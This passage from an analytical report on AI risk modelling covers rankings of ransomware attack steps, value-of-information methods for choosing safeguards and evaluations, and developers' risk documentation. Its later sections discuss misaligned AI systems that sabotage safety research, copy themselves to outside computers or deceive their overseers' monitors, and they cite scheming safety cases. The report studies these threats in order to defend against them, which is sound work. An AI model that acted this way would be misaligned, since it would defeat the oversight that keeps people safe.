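Newer work has not settled the matter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom worried that nobody had shown the method to be valid. The evidence it reviews suggests that language models can supply useful starting distributions, but that these are biased towards well-documented subjects and inconsistent between models. ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

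Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, also see a risk of circularity, because the AI systems making the estimates resemble the ones being assessed. They suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order when the estimates come from different sources. If they do, the order doesn't depend on one set of estimates, but all the sources could still share the same bias.

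### Narrow questions or one broad question

An analyst could skip most of these modelling steps by describing a new AI system to experts and asking how much annual damage they expect. One critic of SaferAI's approach expects this to give better estimates, because experts can consider things that a fixed model leaves out. For example, more criminals will try an attack if it becomes more profitable. Defenders who lose a lot of money will improve their defences, and AI may help them find weaknesses before attackers do.

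Such omissions can affect a ranking. In the invented model, halving the misuse safeguard's failure probability halves the risk of misuse, from 0.001 to 0.0005. If the lower odds of success also halved the number of attempts, the risk would fall to 0.00025. A model that holds attempts fixed would therefore understate the safeguard's benefit. This deterrent effect would be weaker for attackers who aren't motivated by profit, so it wouldn't affect every pathway equally.

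SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. The critic thinks easier agreement is a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and the analyst's choice of model has hidden that disagreement. SaferAI's researchers answer that experts asked a broad question may be imagining different scenarios, so they may not be disagreeing about the risk.

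Narrow questions don't remove that danger. Murray and colleagues themselves warn that experts may picture different methods of attack when they estimate separate steps, so the combined numbers may not describe any coherent attack.

There is little evidence on whether breaking questions down makes expert estimates more accurate. SaferAI's researchers point to the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which cites work from 1988 to 1996 in favour of doing so, but they accept that it may not apply to AI risk models. They have not compared estimates made with and without breaking questions down. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted whether very detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data.

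If a risk is the product of three factors, each with an independent error factor of 3, the result has an error factor of about 6.7. With ten such factors, it is about 32. Breaking the question down is more accurate only if a direct estimate would have a larger error factor than the product. If the errors all run in the same direction, they multiply in full, as they would if every input were tripled. A long chain of narrow questions therefore improves accuracy only if those questions are much easier to answer than the broad one.

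Even an accurate direct estimate of total damage doesn't show how the factors behind it rank. SaferAI's researchers therefore want to keep the detailed model, and would like to use broad estimates to find where it is unrealistic. They have not yet had the time or money to do both. A cheaper compromise would be to ask experts for one broad estimate per scenario, rank the scenarios by those estimates, and use the narrow questions only to rank the steps within each scenario.

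## What have AI risk models found to be dominant, and how firm are the findings?

The ransomware scenario that SaferAI's human experts estimated ranks the steps of an attack and shows how that ranking changes as AI improves. Murray and colleagues also published the reasoning behind most of the starting values, so readers can check how much of the ranking comes from rough inputs.

### The ransomware model and its findings

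Without AI, the most likely values in the model are 10 criminal groups of about ten people each, 200 attempts per group a year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. Multiplying the number of groups by the last three values gives roughly $102 million in damage a year.

SaferAI built the model as a Bayesian network, in which the probability distribution of each quantity depends on the quantities that feed into it. The network starts with an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Cybench is a set of about 40 puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported to companies for a reward. Changing either score changes the distributions that depend on it, and a simulation recalculates the annual damage.

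Murray and colleagues compare three levels of capability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI system that can solve essentially every task in both benchmarks. With the human experts' estimates, SaferAI found that:

- Estimated risk rises much more with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores.
- Without AI, attackers find privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) harder than lateral movement (spreading to other machines). With the AI of late 2025, lateral movement is the harder of the two.
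- Privilege escalation accounts for most of the improvement that late-2025 AI brings to an attack's chance of success, and lateral movement for little of it. At the highest level, the contributions are more even.

### Obstacles and gains

The second finding ranks steps by how much of an obstacle they are. SaferAI takes the negative logarithm of each step's probability of success, given success in the step before, and divides it by the total for all the steps:

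share of obstacle = −ln(pᵢ) / −ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

In a single chain, a step's RAW is 1/p, so −ln(p) is the logarithm of its RAW and ranks the steps in the same order. The logarithm makes the shares add up to 100%. Murray and colleagues' most likely values without AI give the following shares:

| Step | Probability of success | Share of obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 25% |
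| Initial access | 60% | 19% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 16% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 13% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 8% |
| Discovery | 85% | 6% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 6% |
| Collection | 90% | 4% |
| Command and control | 90% | 4% |

(These steps cover the technical attack. Whether the victim then pays is a separate factor, at 30%.)

This measure detects only obstacles that make attacks fail. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), as described in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, instead treats any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck. A slow, expensive step that nearly always works would rank high by resource use and close to zero by SaferAI's measure.

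The third finding ranks steps by how much AI helps with them, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. The analyst switches the factors one at a time from their values without AI to their values with AI, records how much each switch changes the result, and averages over every possible order. Because this model only multiplies, the logarithm of the result changes by the same amount in any order. The calculation therefore reduces to:

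gain from a factor = ln(mean with AI / mean without AI)

SaferAI divides each gain by the sum of all the gains, ignoring minus signs in that sum. An invented attack with three steps shows how the two measures differ:

| Step | Success without AI | Success with AI | Share of obstacle without AI | Share of obstacle with AI | Share of gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execution | 50% | 52% | 42% | 49% | 13% |
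| Privilege escalation | 60% | 75% | 31% | 21% | 76% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 67% | 26% | 30% | 10% |

Execution is the main obstacle throughout but accounts for only 13% of the gain. Privilege escalation accounts for 76%, which is why it ends up as the smallest obstacle. SaferAI's second and third findings are closely connected, because if AI helps mostly with one of two steps that start out about equally hard, the other becomes the harder step.

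The shares of gain also don't measure the size of the gain. If AI raised every factor by 1%, the shares would still add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attackers and halved the damage from each attack, their shares would be +50% and −50%, even though total risk had not changed.

### Was privilege escalation the harder step?

The most likely values in the first table contradict SaferAI's finding. The value for lateral movement (65%) is lower than the value for privilege escalation (70%), so lateral movement is the harder step even without AI.

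The ranges probably explain the difference. Murray and colleagues give 5th and 95th percentiles of 25% and 90% for privilege escalation, and 50% and 80% for lateral movement. They model probabilities with beta distributions, and those that roughly fit these figures have means of about 61% for privilege escalation and 64% for lateral movement. Privilege escalation has the higher most likely value, but its long lower tail lowers its mean, which makes it the harder step on average.

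Murray and colleagues made that range wide because they lacked good statistics, so privilege escalation may rank as the greater obstacle without AI mainly because less is known about it. The gap between the means is also small. The reversal could be real, but the two would change places if AI raised the mean for privilege escalation by only four percentage points and left the mean for lateral movement unchanged.

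The finding that privilege escalation gains the most from late-2025 AI may also reflect only that estimates for the other steps have not yet risen much at that capability level. In the experts' workshop, estimates for privilege escalation rose slightly and steadily as the imagined AI system solved harder tasks. Estimates for initial access were flat at first and then jumped, and those for impact were flat and then rose sharply. The late-2025 level corresponds to the second of the five tasks the experts considered for each benchmark. The later rises in the other steps would also explain why the contributions even out at higher capability levels.

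SaferAI's language model produced different estimates for the same scenario. Its most likely values for late-2025 AI are 61% for execution, 66% for initial access, 76% for privilege escalation, 70% for lateral movement and 82% for impact. Compared with the most likely values without AI, execution accounts for about 41% of the gain across these five steps, privilege escalation for about 17% and lateral movement for about 16%. The comparison is rough because SaferAI's attribution uses means rather than most likely values, but it does not support the idea that privilege escalation stands out.

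### Benchmarks as proxies for attack steps

Each factor in the ransomware model depends on only one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Factors that depend on it |
| --- | --- |
| BountyBench | Initial access, execution, privilege escalation, number of groups, attempts per group |
| Cybench | Lateral movement, impact, extortion, recovery cost, ransom |

The model assigns privilege escalation and lateral movement to different benchmarks, so the comparison between them depends partly on this assignment. If a new AI system improved on BountyBench but not on Cybench, the model would raise the chance of privilege escalation and leave the chance of lateral movement unchanged, regardless of what the system could do on a real network.

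Some of the assignments are weak. Murray and colleagues say that neither benchmark is ideal for lateral movement, and they chose Cybench because a few of its tasks involve several servers. They also use it for extortion, since its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files. Many of the experts found it hard to infer success in ransom negotiations from a puzzle score. Touzet and colleagues similarly say that AI risk estimates in general depend more on what people can measure than on which parts of a scenario matter.

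The assignment also affects the finding that risk responds more to BountyBench than to Cybench. Suppose that going from the easiest to the hardest task multiplies risk by 6 on BountyBench and by 2 on Cybench, and that lateral movement contributes a factor of 1.3 to the Cybench effect. If lateral movement depended on BountyBench instead and contributed the same factor, the BountyBench effect would rise to 7.8 and the Cybench effect would fall to about 1.5.

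Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. BountyBench may be more relevant to its factors, or the five tasks they took from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. If the second is right, the finding would reflect the choice of tasks. It is still useful to benchmark designers, because experts evidently learned more from realistic tasks, but it does not show which capabilities cause the most harm.

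### Which capability level applies now?

The "state of the art" in these models is the AI of October 2025. For Cybench, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about 20 (55%) of the 37 tasks its developer ran. They assumed that it would have failed the other five of the 42 tasks, and that the tasks it solved were the 20 easiest, judged by the fastest human team's time. The hardest of those 20 that the human experts had considered was number 11, which took that team 11 minutes. The next task the experts had considered was number 24, so an AI system that solved four more tasks would have moved the risk model up a level.

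BountyBench doesn't rank its flaws by difficulty, so SaferAI did, mainly with a language model. An OpenAI coding agent had the best published result, finding 5 of 47 flaws with three attempts at each. Those five were ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the risk model treats the agent as able to find flaws 1 to 14 and none harder. In fact, the agent found only two of those 14, along with three ranked much harder.

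The next stage may contain a mistake. For the human estimates, Murray and colleagues set BountyBench to a task they number 13 in one passage and 16 in their list of selected tasks. If 16 is right, the task is above the limit of 14, and they should have used the next task down the list, number 3. The late-2025 results would then describe a more capable AI system than the procedure allows. Murray and colleagues also note that no BountyBench results were available for newer AI models, which probably had the opposite effect of making their estimate of late-2025 capability too low.

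The late-2025 level no longer describes the best AI, because systems have improved greatly since then. The top Cybench score had already more than doubled between February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released and scored about 20%, and that autumn. The right level for a current system depends on which tasks it solves. For example, a system that found a random half of the BountyBench flaws would have a total of about 564 and be placed at task 33. The nearest lower task among the experts' five is the third, task 31. The highest level requires task 47 on BountyBench and task 38 on Cybench.

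An AI system can also reach the top level of one benchmark before the other. If it had solved all of Cybench but only half of BountyBench, neither published ranking would apply to it. The model can calculate a ranking for that combination, which would be a better basis for setting priorities than the published ranking that seems closer.

### Assumptions that could change the order

SaferAI treats the risk factors as independent once the benchmark scores are known, except that it links each step to the one before. But a company with a good security team is probably harder to attack at every step. Suppose an attack has three equally difficult steps, and each step succeeds 90% of the time at half of all companies and 40% of the time at the other half.

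| Step | Success on average | Success given that the earlier steps succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 65% | 65% |
| Second | 65% | 75% |
| Third | 65% | 82% |

As with the monitor and the containment, multiplying the averages gives a figure that is too low, 27% instead of 40%. The correct conditional probabilities make the first step look like the greatest obstacle only because it comes first. The later steps look easy because attackers who get past the first are mostly inside poorly defended companies. A ranking of obstacles by conditional probability can therefore partly reflect the order of the steps.

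The models also hold defences fixed, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. But better defences would not affect every step equally. The researchers cite a security company that detected 44% of ransomware attacks in 2024 through signs of lateral movement. If AI improved that kind of detection, lateral movement would become a greater obstacle than the model suggests.

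A further assumption is that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards. Including the probability that they succeed would scale AI's effect on every step of a scenario, so the ranking of the steps would change very little. The ranking of the scenarios could change, because safeguards probably stop amateurs more often than state hackers. The estimated risk would therefore fall most in scenarios such as phishing by amateurs.

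SaferAI has not yet tested the models against data on real incidents, but Murray and colleagues did check whether the ransomware baseline was plausible. They scaled up the ten groups' income to cover all of the roughly 3,000 people they think work as ransomware affiliates. This gave about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. The check gives some support for the size of the baseline, but it can't confirm the order of the steps or the effect of AI, because many different sets of step probabilities would give the same income.

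Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative questions such as which risks to prioritise. They are right when an error affects everything in the comparison equally. Their estimate of ten criminal groups, for instance, starts from an assumed 700 ransomware affiliates, of which 200 are skilled groups. They estimate that 40% of the skilled groups attack small companies, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those break in through software flaws. The result could be anywhere from 1 to 40. This uncertainty cancels out when they rank the steps of one attack, but not when they rank ransomware against espionage. The uncertainty from the wide range for privilege escalation and the choice of benchmark for each step doesn't cancel out in either case.

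### No common leader in the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues found no single factor that drove the increase in risk across all nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be insignificant in another. Late-2025 AI increased risk most in the amateur phishing scenario, where the language model predicted that AI would help with writing personalised emails and researching targets.

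According to their summary, AI helps most with three attack steps: execution, impact and initial access. The detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation, and show no consistent pattern. In some scenarios, AI appears to make initial access less likely to succeed. A defender could reasonably use these five steps to decide what to look at, but the results don't support a general ranking of them.

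The number of attempts per attacker is not the largest source of change in any scenario. The language model gave plausible reasons for this, such as the greater danger of being caught. But the number of attempts is a quantity, and the language model's tendency to underestimate quantities would produce the same result.

SaferAI also used Borgonovo's measure to find which factors contributed most to the uncertainty in the total. No single factor accounted for most of it, and Murray and colleagues concluded that all four (attackers, attempts, success and damage) contributed to a similar degree. Better data on any one of them would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

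In the infrastructure scenarios, the conclusion can depend on which output the analyst compares. As AI improves, the number of attackers grows more for large electricity companies than for small ones, which suggests that AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. But the number of successful attacks grows less for large companies than for small ones.

### Worms and biological attacks

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers another cyber risk, programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Its model divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. The paper identifies the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking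 on anything.

This doesn't contradict SaferAI's ransomware results. The criminals in SaferAI's model look for companies that haven't fixed known flaws, so they don't need elite exploits. The two models suggest that the dominant obstacle depends heavily on the type of attack, as do SaferAI's nine scenarios. GovAI's separate treatment of willingness is also useful, because AI that removed a technical bottleneck might leave nontechnical ones in place. In SaferAI's workshop, some experts argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was not technical, and pointed out that one gang had required a deposit of one bitcoin.

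For biological risk, Luca Righetti's GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) converts capability test results into risk estimates. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that it answers questions such as how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza.

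A study that measures how many people succeed with and without AI measures its risk factor more directly than a hacking puzzle measures skill at ransom negotiation. But the estimated increase in risk still depends on the baseline, the share of people who succeed without AI. An increase from 5% to 15% triples the number of capable people, while an increase from 40% to 50% raises it by only a quarter. If the baseline is a rough guess, the same 10-point increase could make this step look like the main source of added risk or a minor one.

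Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. If the risk were the same every year, twenty years without an attack would rule out only annual probabilities above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The limit also applies to the whole chain of events, so it can't show which step is keeping the risk low.

### Three leaders from one graph

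A small project from April 2026 shows how much the choice of measure can affect which risk factors appear dominant. In *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, Marx (2026) had a language model read an American biodefence report and write out chains of events leading to harm. Other language models merged events that meant the same thing and estimated the probabilities and harms. This produced a single graph with more than 260 events.

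Marx then ranked the intermediate events by three measures. Betweenness is how often an event lies on the shortest path between two others, and it doesn't use probabilities. The second measure is Birnbaum importance, expressed here in dollars of expected harm. The third is the value of learning an event's probability before choosing what to do.

| Event | Rank by betweenness | Rank by Birnbaum importance | Rank by value of information |
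| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First case goes undetected | 1 | below 50 | not among the 27 listed |
| Vaccines become less effective | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| First wave spreads unchecked | below 50 | 3 | 1 |

Marx built the pipeline in a weekend at a hackathon, mostly with AI-written code, and advises against basing decisions on its results. Safety filters also repeatedly blocked parts of the work, so the graph may leave out dangers that the filters screened out. Better estimates would not necessarily make the three rankings agree, because they measure different things. The undetected first case connects many chains of events, the loss of vaccine effectiveness makes the largest difference to expected harm, and better knowledge of the unchecked first wave would most improve a decision.

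## When does a wrong ranking lead to the wrong safeguard or evaluation?

As with Marx's three measures, people who set priorities for AI safety can choose between three easily confused rankings. They can rank risk factors by how much of the risk each accounts for, safeguards by how much risk each removes for its cost, or uncertain quantities by how likely better evidence is to change a decision. An error in the first ranking does harm only if it changes what somebody does.

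### Choosing between three safeguards

Suppose the developer in the invented model can afford only one of three measures, which all cost the same. The last column shows what an analyst would calculate after tripling all three inputs of pathway C as a precaution.

| Measure | Effect | Risk removed per year | Apparent risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better misuse safeguard | Halves safeguard failures | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
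| Better security | Cuts theft of weights by 90% | 0.00036 | 0.00036 |
| Better monitor | Halves missed misbehaviour | 0.0001 | 0.0027 |

With the true values, the developer buys the better safeguard, and the total risk falls from 0.0016 to 0.0011 a year. The tripled inputs lead the developer to buy the better monitor instead, which lowers the risk only to 0.0015. The mistake leaves the risk 0.0004 a year higher than it would have been, a difference equal to a quarter of the original true total.

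The loss from a wrong choice is the risk that the best measure would have removed minus the risk that the chosen measure removes, both calculated with true values. It doesn't depend directly on how wrong the estimates were. Overestimating pathway C by a factor of 6 leads to the same choice, and so the same loss, as overestimating it by a factor of 27. Choosing better security instead of the better safeguard would lose little, because it removes only 0.00014 less risk.

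A wrong ranking can also lead to the right choice. If the analyst overestimates pathway C by a factor of 4, pathway C wrongly ranks above stolen weights, but the better monitor appears to reduce risk by 0.0004 and the developer still buys the safeguard. Even an error at the top of the ranking can be harmless. Suppose the only available monitor upgrade would prevent one miss in twenty. With the tripled inputs, pathway C appears to carry 79% of the risk, yet the upgrade appears to reduce risk by only 0.00027, less than either alternative.

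Conversely, a developer that always spends its money on the largest risk can choose the wrong safeguard even when every number in its ranking is correct. If the best available safeguard against misuse reduced failures by only a tenth, it would lower the total risk by 0.0001. Better security would lower it by more than three times as much, even though theft accounts for 25% of the risk and misuse for 62.5%.

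The best choice also depends on prices and the budget. If the better safeguard cost $2 million and better security $1 million, security would remove more risk per dollar. But a developer with $2 million and nothing else to spend it on should still buy the safeguard, because it removes more risk in total. If the developer will eventually buy all three measures, a wrong ranking affects only the order. Installing the monitor six months before the safeguard, rather than six months after it, would add about 0.0002 to the risk.

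### What a test of the containment is worth

Before buying anything, the developer could pay for an evaluation. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain how to calculate what such evidence is worth. Their guide is for health researchers, but the method applies to any choice under uncertainty. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the average gain from learning one uncertain quantity exactly before choosing:

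EVPPI(X) = E_X[ max_a E(NB_a | X) ] − max_a E(NB_a)

X is the uncertain quantity, a is an available option, and NB_a is its net benefit, or benefit minus cost in the same units. E is an average over whatever remains uncertain. The first term is the average result if the developer learns X and then picks the best option. The second is the result of picking the option that looks best now. If the same option is best for every possible value of X, the two terms are equal and learning X has no value.

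Suppose the developer has narrowed the choice to the better safeguard and the better monitor. Nobody has tested the containment. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that it fails 2% of the time and a 10% chance that it fails 82% of the time. The average failure probability is 0.10, as in the model.

| | Strong containment (90%) | Weak containment (10%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
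| Better safeguard removes | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Better monitor removes | 0.00002 | 0.00082 | 0.0001 |
| Better of the two removes | 0.0005 | 0.00082 | 0.000532 |

Without a test, the developer buys the safeguard and reduces the annual probability of harm by 0.0005. With a perfect test, it would buy the monitor instead in the one case in ten where containment is weak, and the average reduction would be 0.000532. The difference, 0.000032, is the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). If the harm would cost $10 billion and the choice lasts one year, the developer should pay at most $320,000 for the test.

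Suppose instead that the probability of attempted misuse is uncertain, with a 90% chance of being 0.15 and a 10% chance of being 0.65. The average is still 0.20. The better safeguard removes 0.000375 in the first case and 0.001625 in the second, so it beats both alternatives either way.

| | Misuse attempt | Containment fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FV | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Possible values | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.02 or 0.82 |
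| Total risk at those values | 0.00135 or 0.00385 | 0.00144 or 0.00304 |
| Best measure | Safeguard in both cases | Safeguard or monitor |
| EVPPI | 0 | 0.000032 |

The attempt accounts for five times as much of the risk as the containment and causes about 2.4 times as much variance in the total. It would rank first in most of the rankings in earlier sections. But learning about the attempt has no value for this choice, while a test of the containment could be worth paying for, even though the containment ties for the lowest FV in the model.

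These values apply only to the choice between these measures. Suppose the developer must also decide whether to release the AI system, and will release it only if the total risk is below 0.002. Either quantity could then raise the total above that limit, so learning the probability of an attempt becomes valuable too.

Murray and colleagues recommend prioritising experiments with the highest value of information, which they describe as those that could most change the uncertainty around the risk. This definition is reasonable when the goal is an accurate estimate. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues show that the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is then the expected reduction in variance, the numerator of the first-order Sobol index. But for a developer choosing a safeguard, this definition would favour studying attempts, which can't affect the choice, over testing the containment.

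### Imperfect tests

Real evaluations are imperfect, so the EVPPI is only an upper limit on their value. The expected value of sample information is the average gain from a particular study, allowing for its possible errors.

Suppose a containment test detects weak containment 80% of the time but also wrongly reports 10% of strong containments as weak. A "weak" result raises the probability that containment is weak from 10% to about 47%. The monitor would be the better purchase only if that probability were above 60%, so the developer would buy the same safeguard whatever the test found. The test is therefore worth nothing for this choice, even though perfect information would be worth $320,000.

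If the test wrongly failed only 2% of strong containments, a bad result would raise the chance of weakness to about 82% and change the purchase. The test would then be worth about 0.000017, or $170,000. An evaluation designer who wants to influence this decision should therefore reduce false alarms first.

### Evidence that is valuable only in combination

*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* (Glynn, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that tend to make an EVPPI large: wide uncertainty about the input, a strong influence on the result, and a close decision. Its example is a model, loosely based on a real one, that compares two breast cancer treatments. The new treatment had a 99.5% chance of being the better choice, so more evidence was unlikely to change the decision.

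Only two of the model's 21 uncertain inputs had any value on their own. These were the effects of the new treatment's intensity and of its new technique on how often the cancer returned in the breast. Their values were 0.36 and 0.19 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year across all British patients. A QALY is a year of life weighted by its quality.

Learning both effects together was worth 2.41 QALYs, more than four times the sum of their separate values. Also learning the cancer's usual recurrence rate raised this to 3.47 QALYs, roughly the value of learning everything. That rate had ranked first in a sensitivity analysis, accounting for 46% of the total variation, although learning it alone was worth nothing.

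The same thing can happen with the developer's monitor and containment. Suppose each independently has a 20% chance of being weak, which means it fails 40% of the time, and otherwise fails 2.5% of the time. If the developer tests only one and finds it weak, the better monitor would reduce risk by 0.0004 on average, and the safeguard is still the better choice. If both are tested and found weak, the better monitor would reduce risk by 0.0016. Testing both therefore lowers expected risk by 0.000044, while testing only one has no benefit because it wouldn't change the developer's choice.

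Glynn and colleagues rank inputs by choosing the most valuable one first, then recalculating the value of each remaining input in combination with those already chosen. This works well in their example, but in the developer's case it would select neither test, because neither has any value alone. An analyst who suspects that two defences matter jointly has to calculate the value of testing them together.

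### Why safeguards and evaluations have different priorities

A safeguard is valuable if it removes a lot of risk, even if everyone already knows how much. An evaluation is valuable only if its result might change what somebody does. A thoroughly tested safeguard may therefore be worth improving but not worth testing again. If nobody has tested the containment, a test may be worthwhile even if the developer doesn't plan to improve it.

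An evaluation can also keep a developer from choosing an unnecessary measure. In the earlier example, where the AI system has a 10% chance of being skilled at deceiving its overseers, halving the monitor's misses would reduce the risk by 0.000676 on average, so improving the monitor is a better choice than adding the safeguard. But nearly all of that benefit comes from the possibility that the system is skilled. If an evaluation showed that it was a poor deceiver, the developer would switch to the safeguard, which would reduce the risk by almost 0.0005 more than the improved monitor would.

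Learning which kind of system it has is worth about 0.00045 of the cost of harm to the developer, or $4.5 million if that cost is again $10 billion. That is about 14 times the value of testing the containment in the earlier case. The most valuable thing to measure here is a shared cause that isn't one of the model's eight inputs.

### The value of information uses the same rough inputs

Using these calculations to decide which estimates to improve is circular. Glynn and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the existing probability distributions describe the uncertainty correctly. If they don't, the calculated values are wrong too.

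Suppose an overconfident expert says that the containment could not fail more than 40% of the time. The better monitor would then remove at most 0.0004, so the safeguard would always be the better choice and the test would have an EVPPI of zero. The developer would therefore skip the one test that could have shown the expert's range was too narrow.

Cautious estimates can make a bad decision hard to correct in the same way. With pathway C's inputs tripled, the better monitor appears to remove 0.0027. If a test then showed that the containment's true failure rate is 10%, the apparent benefit would fall to 0.0009, which is still more than the 0.0005 the safeguard removes. The developer would have to correct two of the three inputs to see the right choice, so each test would look pointless on its own.

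The method can still be useful despite this circularity, because an analyst can repeat the calculation with wider ranges and see whether an evaluation gains value. But if the range for a factor was a guess, a result of zero is weak evidence that the factor needs no further study.

### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, applies to the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, but they may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate".

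The estimates help companies decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Companies make this decision using risk tiers, which they must define by what a model can do and which can also include estimates of risk. They also add a safety margin for uncertainty. If a model's risks are unacceptable, they must not proceed with it until they have dealt with the problem.

Judging each risk against its own limit avoids part of the masking problem. If the developer in the invented model accepted at most 0.0008 a year from any one pathway, misuse would exceed the limit whether or not the analyst had inflated pathway C. The inflated estimate would also put pathway C over the limit, so the developer might waste money on it, but the estimate would not justify neglecting misuse.

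The code gives less guidance on choosing among safeguards. It lists options such as filtering inputs, training a model to refuse requests and limiting who has access. The safeguards a company chooses must be appropriate and robust. Companies must also compare the risk with and without their safeguards, which shows the combined effect but not which safeguard contributes most.

For evaluations, the code requires state-of-the-art testing for every serious risk the company identifies, and scrutiny in proportion to the risk. This is sensible for oversight, but a large, well-understood risk could receive more testing than a smaller one whose test results might change a decision. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report for the European Commission's research service, instead recommend reserving costly evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk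 uses.

### What AI developers have documented

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links assessments to safeguards most clearly in a table of capability thresholds. For example, once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to block dangerous answers with filters, test for ways around those filters, restrict access and protect the model's weights. The capability triggers all these measures, without any calculation of how much risk each one removes.

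Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and the August 2026 report contains a real risk decomposition, according to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It covers eight pathways by which a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It separates misalignment known to Anthropic from two unknown kinds, one that appears everywhere and one that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the risk model multiplies, roughly, the likelihood of the misalignment, the harm it would do and its chance of escaping mitigation.

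Anthropic rates most of these factors in words. It rates the likelihood of known misalignment as high and the other two factors as low. For unknown misalignment that appears everywhere, it rates the likelihood as "very low" and the chance of escaping mitigation as "somewhat low". These ratings are too imprecise to show which product is larger. If each "low" covered a hundredfold range, the product of two would cover a ten-thousandfold range.

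Many of the ratings also depend on one claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour from Anthropic's oversight. If that claim is wrong, several low ratings would rise together. By the reasoning above, testing it is a strong candidate for evaluation funding, although the ratings alone can't be used to estimate how valuable that test would be.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company had no plan to release its stronger internal model, but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic lists its planned safety measures in a separate roadmap of public goals, which it updated in April 2026 because it had met two of them.

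Google DeepMind published a detailed safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to show that its models were not capable of scheming against their developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

SaferAI's proposals come closest to using a ranking directly. Murray and colleagues suggest that defenders use the models to find the bottlenecks in an attack and put resources there, and that evaluators study the inputs that cause the most uncertainty or disagreement. Barrett and colleagues call the cyber results tentative and invite criticism of individual values.

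None of these sources documents a developer or regulator choosing one safeguard or evaluation over another because of a numerical ranking of risk factors. Companies and government safety institutes may make such choices in private or describe them in other documents. The documented decisions rely mostly on capability thresholds and overall judgements, so there are few visible cases where a distorted ranking could have caused a wrong choice. Those judgements can still rest on unexamined priorities. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often involve selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most.

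### A safeguard that was switched off

An unchecked assumption can matter more than any estimate in a ranking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The company deployed filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the filters did not run on chats with contractors until April 2026.

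Contractors may be much less likely than other users to attempt misuse, so we can't tell from the number of chats how much risk this added. In the invented model, if a tenth of misuse attempts came through a route where the safeguard was switched off, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.05 to 0.145, and the risk of misuse from 0.001 to 0.0029 a year.

Halving the safeguard's failures where it was running would remove 0.00045. Switching it on everywhere would remove 0.0019, about twice as much as all three of the original measures combined, and would probably cost far less. The developer could have found this option only by checking whether the safeguard was running, not by ranking the model's eight factors more accurately.

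## Which rough estimates should be refined before a ranking is used?

Few analysts can study every input closely, so they must choose which to study first. Nuclear analysts start with deliberately high values, study the items that look significant at those values, and then rank everything again.

### Screen, refine, rank again

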